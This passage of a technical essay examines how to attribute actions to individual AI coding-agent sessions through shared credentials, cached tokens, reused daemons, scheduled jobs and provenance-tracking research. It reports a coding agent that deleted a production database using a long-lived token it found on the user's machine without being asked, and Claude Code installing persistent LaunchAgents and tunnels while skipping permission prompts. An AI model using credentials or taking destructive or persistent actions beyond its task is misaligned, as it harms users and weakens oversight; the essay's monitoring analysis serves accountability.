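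An identifier that follows a request through many services also lets those services combine their data about the person behind it. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays below a certain price and lets them attend a job interview without their employer's knowledge. An airline website could already learn that the person had looked at flights, but services that exchange the purpose and limits of the agent's task along with a common identifier could also infer the condition, the budget and the interview. She notes that a service can recognize software as an agent without identifying its user, but that the information exchanged to establish trust may identify the user anyway.

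Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their chain identifier would let services connect an agent's activity, and by extension the user's, across all the places it reaches. Even without names, a common trace ID reveals that the requests belong to one task and roughly how large the task is. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it, or using a different identifier for each service. At the boundary of an organization, an opaque value could replace the list of earlier participants. Whoever holds the key or the table that connects the identifiers can still follow the trace, and that person's records become more necessary and more sensitive.

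The objection is weaker for a daemon on the developer's own computer, where the same person usually controls the harness, the daemon and both logs. It matters more when the daemon contacts a system someone else controls. If session B asks Docker to download an image from a public registry, the registry does not need B's session identifier or trace ID, so the daemon can log them locally and leave them out of its request to the registry.

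## How shared credentials hide the session

Session tokens distinguish two sessions only if each session has its own. Often an agent uses a credential that is already on the machine, such as the developer's cloud key, which the developer, other sessions and perhaps a nightly script also use. When a request arrives with a shared credential, the receiver's log narrows the sender down to the people and programs that could use that credential at that moment.

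A shared credential can reach more people than its owner intended. For example, pasting it into a team chat shares it with everyone there.

### Five candidates behind one token

Suppose the developer keeps a token for a hosting company in a file on their laptop. Three agent sessions, A, B and C, can read the file, and so can a scheduled job that backs up the shop every night. One afternoon the test copy of the shop's database disappears, and the hosting company's log contains this invented entry:

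`14:05:32 DELETE /volumes/shop-test token=tok_51 ip=203.0.113.7 client=curl/8.5.0 status=204`

| Fact in the log | Whom it rules out | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Token `tok_51` | Anyone without the token | Developer, A, B, C, scheduled job |
| Time 14:05:32 | The job, which ran from 02:00 to 02:03, and C, which ended at 13:40 | Developer, A, B |
| Address 203.0.113.7 | Nobody on the laptop | Developer, A, B |
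| Client `curl/8.5.0` | Nobody | Developer, A, B |

The time helps only because the developer knows when each candidate was running. It is weaker evidence for ruling out C than for ruling out the job, since C could have left a command running in the background.

The address belongs to the office router, so everything on the laptop shares it. If the job had run on a server elsewhere, the address would have ruled it out. The address also makes it less likely that someone outside the office used a stolen or forgotten copy of the token.

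The client program is weak evidence of which session sent the request. The developer might settle on A because its transcript contains a `curl` command and B's contains only a script, `cleanup.sh`, but a script can run `curl` too. If the developer finds a delete request for `shop-test` in the script, and A's command only listed the volumes, B is the only session whose known commands fit the log. The developer remains a possible sender too. They may remember that they didn't delete the volume, but an auditor reading the same records can't rule them out that way.

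When a token narrows the candidates to three sessions, it gives no reason to prefer one over another, but that doesn't mean each has a one-in-three chance of being responsible. Any evidence favoring one has to come from the transcripts or some other record.

### Membership of the docker group

On most Linux systems, the `docker` group owns Docker's socket, so root and any process in that group can connect to it. Docker's ordinary log doesn't identify the caller, so any process that had access at the time could have made the request.

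The group's current member list can omit people who still have access to the socket. Linux gives a process its groups at login, and child processes inherit them. If an administrator removes a colleague from the group, a terminal that the colleague already had open can still reach the socket. The possible requesters also include containers that someone started with access to the socket.

Logging the peer's UID would rule out the colleague, but not the scheduled job, the developer or any of the three sessions, because they all run as user 1000.

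### A cloud or Kubernetes profile on disk

Cloud tools usually keep their credentials in a file and sort them into profiles. The `aws` command reads `~/.aws/credentials`, and `kubectl`, the command for Kubernetes, reads `~/.kube/config`. Profile names stay on the laptop, so a developer who made three profiles called `session-a`, `session-b` and `session-c`, all with the same key, would see no difference between them in the cloud provider's log.

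For a request with a long-lived AWS key, CloudTrail records the user name and the key's identifier, along with the time, source address, client program and details of the request. If the profile uses a role instead, the record contains the role and a "role session name", a label the caller chooses. When the profile doesn't set one, the `aws` command generates one from the time, such as `botocore-session-1796461200`, which doesn't help someone looking for session B.

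Kubernetes is similar. If an administrator has turned on its audit log, each entry contains the user name and groups, the source address, the client program, the action and the object. Three sessions that run the same version of `kubectl` with the same profile produce entries that differ only in the action, the object and the time.

In guidance on managing agents' identities, AWS describes a first level of maturity at which audit trails don't clearly separate agents from people. At the second level, each agent has its own role, and CloudTrail logs its activity separately. An investigator could then rule out the developer, but would still have to consider every session that shared the role.

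### Keys held by ssh-agent

Despite its name, `ssh-agent` has nothing to do with AI. It is a small background program that keeps a user's private keys unlocked in memory, so that the user doesn't have to type a passphrase for every SSH connection. An `ssh` command asks it for a signature over a Unix socket, and the server checks the signature against the public key. OpenSSH, the usual server, then logs a line like this:

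`Accepted publickey for deploy from 203.0.113.7 port 51514 ssh2: ED25519 SHA256:q3Vf…`

The SSH server's log line for a login contains the account on the server, the client's address and port, and the key's fingerprint. It proves that the client could obtain a signature from that key, which any of the developer's processes could do. `ssh-agent` checks that a request comes from its own user or root, but it doesn't normally record which process asked.

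The developer can add a key with `ssh-add -c`, which makes `ssh-agent` show an approval dialog before each use. The dialog identifies the key but not the process requesting it, so a developer with three sessions open can approve a request without knowing which session made it.

Some people forward `ssh-agent` to a remote machine so they can connect to other machines from there. While the forwarding lasts, the candidate set also includes their processes on the remote machine and that machine's root user.

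The port number can narrow the set of candidates more than anything else in the line. Port 51514 belonged to one connection, and the laptop's kernel tracked which process held it while that connection was open. If a monitor on the laptop recorded outgoing connections with their process numbers, the developer could match its record to the server's log line. But many office and home routers replace the port on the way out, and the server then logs the router's port instead of the laptop's.

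### One database account behind a connection pool

Opening a database connection takes time, so many applications keep a small pool of open connections under one account and reuse them as requests arrive. If A, B and C all query the shop's PostgreSQL database through a pool, the database receives every statement from the same account and usually from the same address.

PostgreSQL logs failed statements by default but not successful ones, so a successful `DROP TABLE` leaves no line in the log unless the administrator has turned on statement logging. With that on, and with the account and address added to each line, the log might contain this:

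`14:05:32 [7781] shop@shop 127.0.0.1 LOG: statement: DROP TABLE orders`

The number 7781 identifies the PostgreSQL process that serves one of the pool's connections, not the client's process. In transaction mode, PgBouncer, a widely used pool for PostgreSQL, may use that connection for A in one transaction and for B in the next. An investigator who treats all the lines with 7781 as one session's work will mix up A's actions with B's and miss whatever A did over another connection.

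hoop.dev's *Non-human identity vs shared service accounts*, from a company that sells access controls, gives the example of three agents with one Postgres login and concludes that nobody can tell which one ran a query. That is true if the login is the only evidence. But some labels can pass through the pool. A client can set an application name for its connection, and PgBouncer has an option, off by default, that adds the client's address and port to it. A client can also put a trace ID in a comment inside the SQL statement, and PostgreSQL logs the comment with the rest of the text. These values are unverified, like any label, but they can reduce three candidates to one when the programs that set them work correctly.

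### When the next session uses a cached token

When several sessions share a token, an action logged under it can be traced to a set of sessions that includes the right one. A token that belongs to one session can be more misleading, because if a tool saves it and another session picks it up, the second session's actions are traced to the first.

| Time | What happens | What the receiver logs |
|---|---|---|
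| 09:00 | A launcher obtains an eight-hour token for session A, and a command-line tool saves it in the developer's home directory | Nothing yet |
| 10:30 | Session A ends | Nothing |
| 11:15 | Session B runs the same tool, which finds a saved token that is still valid | Nothing yet |
| 11:16 | The tool deletes a volume for B | Session A deleted the volume |

The token passes all the receiver's checks at 11:16 because it is genuine and still valid. The error is in the cache, where the tool looks up saved tokens by user and service but not by session. As a result, the log entry can be traced to only one session, which is the wrong one.

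If the harness recorded when A ended, the developer could notice that the request came 46 minutes later. If A had still been running, nothing in the receiver's log would look odd, and only the transcripts would show that B, not A, had run the command.

The `aws` command has a cache of this kind. It saves a role's temporary credentials in `~/.aws/cli/cache` and reuses them until they are close to expiring. If the profile sets a role session name, that name is part of the cache key, so B doesn't get credentials saved under A's name. If the command generates the name instead, it leaves the name out of the cache key, and B gets the credentials that A obtained. CloudTrail then shows the same access key ID and session name for both, so anyone who had earlier matched that name to A would attribute B's requests to A.

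SSH can similarly reuse a connection. With connection sharing, the first `ssh` command logs in and later commands to the same server go through its connection. If A opens the connection and B uses it, the server authenticates only once and, at its default log setting, doesn't log a second line for B.

A tool can avoid the problem by including the session identifier when it looks up a saved token. Steele's program does something close to this by tying saved credentials to the result of its agent detection. A launcher can also give each session its own cache directory, or revoke the token when the session ends. Shorter token lifetimes help less than one might expect, because two sessions often run at the same time.

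### The Railway deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds. According to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written OECD summary, the agent ran in the code editor Cursor and used the model Claude Opus 4.6. The summary reports significant data loss, but the hosting company, Railway, says it later recovered all the data.

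Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account of the incident. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem, and nobody had told it to delete a database. It found a long-lived Railway token on the user's machine and used it to send a single `volumeDelete` request. The post prints the request, which contains the token, the operation and the volume's identifier, but no field for an agent or a session. Railway's API handled the request as it would have handled one from a command-line tool or an automated build.

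Abdelwahab doesn't include a log entry, so Railway may have recorded more, such as an address or a client program. But the command in the post comes from the public complaint that made the deletion known, not from Railway's records, so the evidence that an agent sent the request seems to have come from the customer's side.

The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also issues tokens for a single workspace or project. A narrower token would have limited the damage, and narrow tokens can also help with tracing. A token that works only for the test project can't have deleted a production volume, so anyone who had only that token can be ruled out.

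### How common sharing is

The largest recent survey comes from Postman, which sells tools for building and using APIs. It questioned 8,953 developers, architects and executives for its *2026 State of the API Report*. According to ITmedia's *AIエージェントが増えるのに「人間向けAPIのまま」では何が問題か*, 30.1 percent of organizations let agents share the credentials of ordinary API clients, and 39.7 percent had not started work on credentials and identity for agents. The article also says 22.1 percent kept credentials in environment variables or `.env` files, where any session that runs as the same user can usually read them. About a third had given every agent its own identity, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (2026).

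News reports disagree about what one widely repeated number from this survey measures. Help Net Security reports that 43.2 percent of companies that design their APIs first let agents share ordinary credentials, against 23.0 percent of companies that don't. ITmedia gives 43.2 percent as the share of API-first companies with agents in production, against 16.7 percent of the others. The two figures may happen to be equal, or one article may have taken its number from the wrong row. Postman cautions that the comparison shows only a correlation, and that its API-first group contains more executives, who may not know what their teams do.

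*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a smaller survey, in which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, questioned 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Respondents could choose several answers to the question of how an agent's identity appears when it acts.

| Identity that agents use | Share of organizations |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
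| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| A dedicated identity for the agent | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

In the survey behind the Cloud Security Alliance's press release *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 32 percent of respondents said they could distinguish agents' actions from people's "very clearly". The 68 percent that the release leads with is everyone else, and may include people who could do it fairly well, so the result is milder than the title suggests. In the same survey, 69 percent agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to the context or person behind them, though only 25 percent agreed strongly and nobody tested whether they could.

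Companies with a commercial interest in the subject were behind both surveys. Postman sells a product that keeps keys away from agents. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the second survey and helped write its questions. Still, both surveys found that credential sharing is common, and another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance found that agents usually authenticate with fixed API keys, passwords or shared service accounts.

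None of the published figures covers sharing between sessions. A company that gives Claude Code its own account could truthfully report a dedicated identity, even if forty sessions a day use that account. Sharing between sessions is therefore probably more common than any of these percentages indicates.

### The case for sharing

People share credentials because an existing one works immediately and already has the right permissions. Control Institute's *AI Agent Identity vs. Shared API Keys* describes an existing credential as the fastest option, since nobody has to open a ticket. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise notes that a long-lived key is often the quickest way to get a trial agent running. Sharing also means storing and replacing one secret instead of dozens, with fewer secrets that can leak.

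Avoiding shared accounts takes work. In Baron's survey, 43 percent of respondents said that setting up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent takes one to ten days of effort, and another 7 percent said it takes more than ten. Baron suggests that this makes shared accounts a practical shortcut. A columnist in SC Media is more critical, writing that such shortcuts work well enough to ship and then accumulate.

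Sharing credentials causes few problems for a developer who runs one session at a time, because the transcript usually shows who did what. The problems grow with the number of sessions. Control Institute points out that revoking a shared key to stop one agent also cuts off every other program that uses it. For teams that can't yet issue separate credentials, it recommends granting an exception with an owner and an end date, and filtering or tagging requests by source to preserve some attribution.

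### Short-lived credentials for each session

A launcher can remove much of the daily effort by obtaining a credential for each session automatically. With SSH, it can request a signed certificate for session B that is valid for an hour and has the key ID `session-B`. OpenSSH then includes that ID in the login line of the server's log. The administrator configures the server to trust the signing key once and doesn't need to add an entry for each session.

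The arrangement fails if the launcher loads B's certificate into the `ssh-agent` that all the sessions share, because A can then log in with it too. The launcher also needs a long-lived credential to request the short-lived ones. If the sessions can use that credential too, the issuer's record shows only that one of them requested a token for session B.

### An intermediary that holds the shared key

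If a service offers only one key, an intermediary can hold the key and forward the sessions' requests. The service's log doesn't change, but the intermediary adds its own log in five steps.

1. Session B sends its request to the intermediary with a credential that only B has.
2. The intermediary checks the credential and logs the session and the request.
3. It adds the shared key and forwards the request.
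4. The service carries out the request, logs the shared key and responds.
5. The intermediary logs the result and any request ID that the service returned.

The daemon should write the first log entry before it uses the key. If it wrote everything at the end and crashed halfway, a volume could be deleted without any record of the session. The request ID lets an investigator connect the two logs without relying on their clocks. AWS, for example, returns an ID with each response and records the same ID in CloudTrail.

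Postman's Passport follows this general design. According to Help Net Security's *Postman Passport controls API access without exposing credentials* (2026), the real key stays in the customer's own systems, and an agent gets a reference that is useless without the proxy and tied to the identity that requested it. Agents can have temporary identities for single tasks. Postman promises full attribution for every call, but that can only cover calls that go through the proxy.

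Suppose the developer installs such an intermediary but forgets to delete an old copy of the key from a `.env` file. That day, the service logs 41 requests with the key and the intermediary logs 40. The 40 matching entries still show which session's credential came with each request. The remaining request bypassed the intermediary, so the intermediary can't help identify its sender. Anyone who could read that file might have sent it, including session B, even if the intermediary logged all of B's other requests.

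The agent in the Railway case found its token this way, on the user's disk. An intermediary would have had no record of that deletion as long as the token in the file still worked. A developer who sets up an intermediary should therefore issue a new token that only the intermediary can read, then revoke the old one. Any program that still depends on the old token will then fail, which shows the developer what else was using it.

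## How long-lived daemons separate requests from effects

Even when a daemon logs the right caller for every request, it can be unclear which request deleted a file. This is rarely a problem with `docker volume rm`, because the client waits while the daemon deletes the volume. Other daemons accept a request, answer at once and do the work later, alongside work for other clients. There may then be records of both the request and the effect but none linking them, because the daemon kept that link only in memory.

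### From a request to a deleted folder

For example, a small storage daemon might hold the shop's product images. It logs the client process and agent session behind each request. A separate monitor records every file the daemon deletes and the thread that deleted it. Session B asks the daemon to delete all images that no page uses.

1. A listener thread reads B's request, logs it and puts a job in a queue.
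2. The daemon answers "accepted", and B's client exits.
3. Worker thread 7, which has just finished a job for session A, takes B's job and works out that it covers the folder `summer`.
4. Another program is using a file in that folder, so the worker puts the job back in the queue for a second attempt.
5. Half a minute later, worker thread 3 deletes the folder.

B is in the request log and `summer` is in the monitor's record, but neither record contains both. The thread number doesn't connect them, since thread 3 takes whatever job comes next. B's client has exited by the time of the deletion, so the daemon has only the peer credentials and other details it saved earlier.

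Some daemons also merge requests. If session A asks for a cleanup while session B's job for the same cleanup is still waiting, the daemon may keep one job for both. If that job stores only the first requester, the log will list B and omit A. But the daemon would have deleted the folder even if only one session had asked, so the deletion can't be attributed to a single session. An accurate record lists both requests in the order they arrived.

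Caches make effects harder to trace. Suppose the daemon's cache holds up to 1,000 thumbnails and is full. When A requests a new one, the daemon deletes an old one it created for B. A's request caused that deletion, although A never mentioned the file. A daemon may also collect changes in memory and write them to disk together, so one write can contain changes from both sessions.

### When session B reuses a daemon that A started

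Some daemons start only when they are first needed. They inherit the markers of the session that started them and keep those markers while they work for other sessions.

Gradle, a build tool used mainly for Java, runs builds in a long-lived daemon. The `gradle` command is a small client that looks for a suitable idle daemon and starts one if it finds none. According to Gradle's manual, a daemon is suitable if its Gradle version, Java version and Java settings match the request. The client does not consider which agent session made the request. The daemon keeps running until it has been idle for three hours or the machine runs low on memory.

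| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | Session A runs a build, and the Gradle client starts daemon process 50112 |
| 09:04 | The build ends, the client exits and the daemon waits |
| 09:30 | Session A ends |
| 10:10 | Session B runs `gradle clean`, and process 50112 deletes the project's build directory |

Gradle's build steps, called tasks, run inside the daemon, as Bo Zhang explains in an article for Gradle. The daemon, process 50112, therefore deletes the directory, and a log of process starts traces 50112 to A. If a launcher gave A its own cgroup, the daemon is still in it, so a monitor with one cgroup per run would list the deletion under A, even though A ended forty minutes before the deletion.

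The result also depends on timing. If A's build had still been running at 10:10, its daemon would have been busy, so Gradle would have started another one for B. The same command would have left B's markers on the deletion.

Environment variables can identify either session A or session B, depending on which process an investigator checks. Gradle's client sends its own variables with each build. Cédric Champeau, a Gradle developer, explained in a message quoted by Alan (2017) that the daemon then changes its environment to match the client's. A test program that the daemon starts for B should therefore have B's session variable. But the daemon's own `/proc/50112/environ` still contains A's, because that file doesn't reflect changes a program makes to its environment after starting (Linux man-pages, *proc_pid_environ(5)*).

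The daemon also doesn't use all of the client's settings. *Some system properties (e.g. user.home) are not forwarded to the daemon* (Daley, 2013) lists client settings that the daemon ignores unless the user gives them on the command line. Gradle closed the report in 2017 without changing this.

A Gradle daemon runs one build at a time, so a record of each build's session, start time and end time would be enough to separate one session's effects from another's. Each daemon process logs all its builds to a single file, which Gradle deletes after 14 days by default.

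Commands sent over a shared SSH connection are harder to attribute because agent sessions A and B can use it at the same time. If A opened the connection, A's `ssh` process, called the master, handles all of the connection's traffic on the laptop. On the server, B's command descends from A's login and has A's audit session number. The port number in the server's log also leads to A.

tmux is a program that keeps terminal windows open after the user disconnects. Agents can use it to run things like a test server in the background. The first `tmux` command starts a server, which copies that command's environment and gives it to the shells it opens later. In one user's test, a script set a variable to 123 and opened a tmux window, then ran again with 555. Both windows had 123. If A starts the tmux server and B then opens a window through it, B's shell can have A's session identifier in its environment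 and a tmux server started by A as its parent.

tmux has an option, `update-environment`, for copying chosen variables from the client when somebody creates or reattaches a tmux session (a group of windows, unrelated to an agent session). According to an answer in *How do I start tmux with my current environment*, shells that are already open keep their old values. The session variables of Claude Code and Codex aren't on the default list, so the developer would have to add them. The server exits once it has no tmux sessions left, as the manual for tmux notes, so one forgotten window can keep A's variables in circulation for weeks.

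| Reused daemon | Ancestry of B's effect | Session variable |
|---|---|---|
| Gradle | A started the daemon | B's in programs the daemon starts for B, if Gradle applies it; A's in the daemon's own `/proc` file |
| SSH master | A's `ssh` process on the laptop, A's login on the server | Usually none on the server |
| tmux | A started the server | A's, unless tmux updates it |

Some harnesses now have their own daemons. Anthropic's *Corporate launcher* describes a background service that Claude Code starts on demand. The service keeps standby sessions ready and restarts sessions after an update or a crash. Claude Code can also open teammate sessions in tmux. The process ancestors of such a session are weak evidence of who assigned its task, because the process may have started before the task existed.

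In all these cases A's markers correctly show who started the daemon, but it is a mistake to apply them to everything the daemon does afterwards. A monitor should stop passing on a session's markers at any process that takes requests from other sessions, and record "unknown" for that process's effects until it has evidence about the request.

### Instructions that run after the session has ended

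When session B reuses session A's daemon, B makes a live request that better logging could record, but a scheduled job may run without one.

On Linux, a systemd timer consists of two files, one containing a schedule, such as 03:00 every night, and the other a command. If session B creates a timer to delete old uploads, systemd runs the command that night and every night after. As with a service started through `systemd-run`, the process that deletes the uploads has none of B's markers.

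A Docker container can do the same through its restart policy. Suppose B runs `docker run --restart always` with an image that reloads the shop's test data each time it starts. When the machine reboots two weeks later, Docker starts the container again and the reload erases the developer's edits to the test data. Docker's events will show the container starting, but no client sent a request at that time, so the request to trace is B's `docker run` from two weeks earlier.

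The trace has to go through the stored instruction, meaning the timer's files or the container's settings. An investigator needs to know who created it, who enabled it and who has changed it since. These may be different sessions. If session A wrote `cleanup.sh`, session B scheduled it and the developer later edited its list of folders, the file's modification time reflects only the developer's edit.

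### The LaunchAgents in Elastic's case

The Mac equivalent of a user's systemd timer is a LaunchAgent, a settings file that makes launchd, the system's first process, start a program at login or at intervals. Elastic, which sells security software, investigated a developer's Mac on which Claude Code had installed several LaunchAgents on 23 July 2026.

Claude Code was running with a flag that let it skip permission prompts. Shells it started logged in to a web application through a public address, fetched spending figures, and opened a tunnel, which makes a service on a laptop reachable from the internet. They then created or changed LaunchAgents whose names referred to a server, several tunnels and a watchdog. The watchdog ran every 60 seconds, and Elastic thinks the group was meant to keep a local dashboard and its tunnels running.

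One of the tunnel programs was ngrok. In Elastic's earliest record of it that day, its parent process is a shell. In later records, it also appears under launchd. The LaunchAgent with "ngrok" in its name probably started the later process, though Elastic doesn't state this. An investigator could confirm it by comparing the program path in the LaunchAgent's file with the path of the running process.

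| Question | What the record showed |
|---|---|
| What wrote and loaded the LaunchAgents? | Shells and helper programs descended from Claude Code |
| Which agent session? | Elastic reconstructed one from ancestry and sequence, and reports no session identifier |
| What started ngrok later? | launchd |
| Was it remote administration of the developer's own dashboard, or something worse? | Elastic left both readings open |

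Alerts about VPN and tunnel programs began on 20 July, so the session on the 23rd can't account for all the activity on the machine. Elastic also had no command-line arguments for one tunnel program, `cloudflared`, and could only reconstruct a typical command.

The installation is the evidence that connects the job to Claude Code. Elastic notes that shells and temporary files disappear when a session ends, while LaunchAgents remain. A watchdog that runs every 60 seconds starts 1,440 times a day, always from launchd. If a monitoring system keeps process records for 30 days, on day 31 it still has about 43,000 starts of the watchdog but may have lost the one event that connects them to an agent. Monitoring systems therefore need to keep records of installed jobs for as long as the jobs exist.

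### Dependency explosion

When the records don't show what happened inside a daemon, a cautious investigator has to assume that any of the daemon's effects may depend on any request it received earlier. Researchers who trace computer attacks call the result dependency explosion, or dependence explosion.

If the storage daemon receives 200 requests and then deletes 50 files, there are 200 × 50 = 10,000 possible links between requests and deletions. If each deletion had one cause, 50 of those links are true and the other 99.5 percent are false. If the daemon instead deletes one file after every four requests, the order of events rules out some links. The first deletion then has 4 possible causes, the second has 8 and the last has 200, for a total of 5,100. Possible links also spread to other programs. If a backup program reads one of the daemon's files, every file it writes afterwards may depend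 on everything the daemon received before that read.

The explosion matters less for tracing agent sessions, because the investigator needs to identify the session, not the exact request. If all 200 requests came from A, then A must have requested the deletions, whichever request caused each one. But if B sent the first request and A sent the other 199, both sessions are candidates for all 50 deletions.

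### BEEP's units of work

A daemon usually handles its requests one after another in a loop. In *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, Lee, Zhang and Xu (2013) used this structure to reduce dependency explosion. Their system, BEEP, treats each pass through such a loop as a separate unit of work and links effects to units instead of to the whole process. They examined 94 long-running Linux programs, from web servers to text editors, and found this kind of loop in all of them.

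The web server Apache, one of the BEEP paper's examples, works much like the made-up storage daemon. A listener thread accepts a connection and puts it in a queue, and a worker thread takes it out and answers the request. One request therefore consists of at least two units in two threads. BEEP has to connect these units without also connecting units from other requests, and it does so in four steps.

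1. It runs the program on ordinary tasks and finds the outer loops that read input or write output. In Firefox, this reduced 25,564 loops to 9.
2. It looks for places where one unit writes an item to memory and another reads it, with a different item for each request. Apache's queue entries fit this pattern. A log buffer that every unit updates does not, so BEEP ignores it.
3. It modifies the program to write an audit record at the start of each unit and at each of these handovers.
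4. To trace an effect, it goes backwards through the audit log, from the effect to its unit, from there to the unit that handed over the work, and so on to the original input.

BEEP's main demonstration involved a harmful program that had reached a computer through a link in an email. The user had viewed 14 emails and visited 11 websites in 29 minutes. The ordinary audit log linked the file to Firefox, and Firefox to 225 network connections. Choosing the connection closest in time would have led to Google, because Firefox had queued the file for another thread to save and had handled 21 harmless connections before that thread saved it. BEEP traced the file to the right website and email.

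| Test | Links with the ordinary audit log | Links with BEEP |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the harmful program | 354 | 23 |
| Consequences of a break-in | 2,135 | 4 |
| Route of a leaked document | 51 | 6 |
| 100 random files from a day's use, average | 786 | 67 |

For the 100 files, BEEP's graphs were 13.5 times smaller on average. The modified programs ran less than 1.4 percent slower. The logs grew by 12.28 percent on average, but Firefox's grew by 37 percent.

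A smaller graph is only better if the missing links were false. Lee and colleagues could check that in the three attacks, which they had staged themselves, but for the 100 files they compared only graph sizes. BEEP also deliberately drops connections through caches, which they consider uninteresting for investigating attacks. These connections may matter for agent sessions. If A's build leaves a faulty result in a cache and B's build uses it, B's output depends on A, and BEEP could miss that.

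BEEP would need changes before it could handle the Docker daemon. It assigns each event to a unit by the event's thread, but the daemon is written in Go, whose programs run many small tasks on a few threads and can move a task between threads partway through. BEEP also needs training runs for every program, and these were 10 to 200 times slower than normal runs.

A later system, *MPI* (2017), avoids the training by having programmers mark in the source code where each task begins, such as work on a browser tab or an edited file. MPI produced cleaner graphs than BEEP with much lower overhead. Docker, Gradle and tmux are open source, so their developers could add such marks. A developer willing to add them could instead have the daemon log a request number directly.

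### Charging a server's work to its clients

Operating system researchers met the same problem earlier when accounting for processor time. An operating system normally charges processor time to a process. A web server may handle thousands of connections in one process, so the process's total doesn't show when one client is using most of the machine. *Resource containers* (Banga, Druschel and Mogul, 1999) proposed charging the work to the client's activity instead. A resource container is a kernel account for one activity, such as serving one connection, and is unrelated to Docker's containers.

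The server creates a resource container for each new connection and binds the thread handling the connection to that container. The kernel then attributes the thread's work to the container, along with the kernel's own work on network traffic. When the thread switches to another connection, the server binds it to that connection's container. If a separate helper process has to produce the response, the server passes the container to the helper, and the kernel attributes the helper's work to the same container.

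Banga and colleagues explain that charging resource use to each thread would not be enough, because one connection may need several threads, sometimes in different processes, and one thread may serve several connections in turn. For the same reasons, a thread number is poor evidence of which agent session requested an action.

The prototype of resource containers ran in Digital UNIX, a commercial operating system of the time. Creating a new container for every web request left the server's speed effectively unchanged. In another test, four heavy requests in helper processes cut the server's output of ordinary pages to 44 percent of its maximum. Because containers tracked work even when it moved to another process, an administrator could limit all the helpers together to 30 or 10 percent of the processor, and the system kept almost exactly to the limit.

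For tracing, the account could contain a request number instead of processor time. The kernel would copy the number into the audit record of each deletion, whichever thread or process performed it. No common system does this. Linux cgroups track resource use in a similar way, but the Docker daemon normally stays in one cgroup whichever client it is serving.

The design relies on the server to switch accounts at the right moment. If the server takes B's job from the queue but doesn't switch, the kernel will charge B's work to A. The kernel also charges a thread's work to only one account at a time, so a job that serves both A and B would need its own account that lists both.

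### Agent-Warden's four rules

BEEP and resource containers predate AI agents. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks an agent's influence through Linux from outside the programs involved. Its monitor uses eBPF to mark the agent's process and passes the mark on according to four rules.

| Event | Rule |
|---|---|
| A marked process starts another | The child inherits the mark, and a process that loads a different program keeps it |
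| A marked process writes to a file | The file gets the mark and keeps it if somebody renames the file |
| An unmarked process reads a marked file | The process gets the mark |
| A marked child process ends | Its parent gets the mark |

The second and third rules cover a connection that process lineage misses. In the test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it. Later, a program that the agent had not started read the file. An ordinary trace from inside the agent's software stopped at the script, while Agent-Warden's trace continued to that program. A note that one agent session leaves in a file for the next would connect the two sessions in a similar way.

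Cui and colleagues ran the test 30 times in each of four settings, combining two ways of storing the marks with two types of processor. Agent-Warden reconstructed the expected chain in all 120 runs. Every run used the same prepared task, so the result shows that the rules work reliably on that chain, but not how many false connections they would produce in a day of ordinary use. In a separate stress test, the monitor added 0.2 to 3.5 percent to the running time.

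The fourth rule deliberately includes too much, because a parent may never use what its child produced. Cui and colleagues also report that if the original parent has already exited, the mark may go to systemd instead. Under the rules, systemd would also get the mark if it read a timer file that an agent wrote, and would then pass it to every service it started afterwards. Marks on files, however, disappear after a reboot, and sometimes earlier if memory runs short, so a timer that an agent created last month may have lost its mark.

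### Why tracking sockets is not enough

Agent-Warden doesn't yet follow Unix sockets, which Cui and colleagues list as future work along with pipes, shared memory and network connections. When session B runs `docker volume rm`, the `docker` command has the mark, but the mark doesn't reach the daemon that deletes the volume.

An obvious extension would treat a socket like a file, so that a daemon gets the mark when it reads a request from a marked client. The formula behind the rules shows what would happen next:

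τₜ₊₁ = τₜ ∨ (τₜ ⊗ Cₜ)

Here τₜ is a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each process or file marked at time t. Cₜ describes the current event, such as a read from a particular file. The multiplication ⊗ finds what the event newly marks, and ∨, a logical "or", adds this to the existing marks. The formula never turns a one back into a zero, so after the first request from any agent, the Docker daemon would stay marked until it restarted, and everything it did in that time would be marked too.

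A single mark can't distinguish A from B anyway. Suppose the monitor had a separate mark for each session.

| Event | Marks on the Docker daemon afterwards | Sessions linked to the effect |
|---|---|---|
| A lists the running containers | A | No effect |
| B deletes a volume | A, B | A and B |
| C asks for Docker's version | A, B, C | No effect |
| The daemon trims one of its own logs | A, B, C | A, B and C, though none of them asked |

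The marks would also travel back to clients through the daemon's replies, so A's next `docker ps` would pick up the marks of B and C. When that command ended, the fourth rule would pass them to A's shell. A's later files would then have all three marks, even files unrelated to Docker. The result would be dependency explosion again, with the monitor linking nearly every effect to nearly every session by the end of a busy day.

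Tracking sockets becomes useful if the monitor can also identify where one request ends and the next begins inside the daemon. The monitor can then apply B's mark to B's request and its effects, and leave the daemon itself unmarked. It has to get those boundaries from the daemon or from a method like BEEP's.

### What a daemon should store

A daemon has the missing information when a request arrives and only has to keep it. It can number each request, save the caller's identity with that number, and copy both to each later step of the work.

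| When | What the daemon stores |
|---|---|
| A request arrives | A new request number, the client process, the agent session if known, and how the daemon identified it |
| The daemon queues a job | The request number, inside the job |
| The daemon merges two requests | Both numbers, in order of arrival |
| The daemon tries a job again | The same numbers and a count of attempts |
| The job changes something | The numbers, the object and the result |
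| The daemon creates a lasting object, such as a container or a timer | The request number and the caller's identity, in the object's own record |
| That object acts later | The object's identifier and the requests that created and last changed it |

For the folder `summer`, the storage daemon's log might then contain these lines:

`10:15:02 request=812 pid=48230 session=B source=env action=delete-unused`

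`10:15:02 job=377 requests=812`

`10:15:09 request=815 pid=48377 session=A source=env action=delete-unused`

`10:15:09 job=377 requests=812,815`

`10:15:33 job=377 attempt=2 requests=812,815 deleted=summer`

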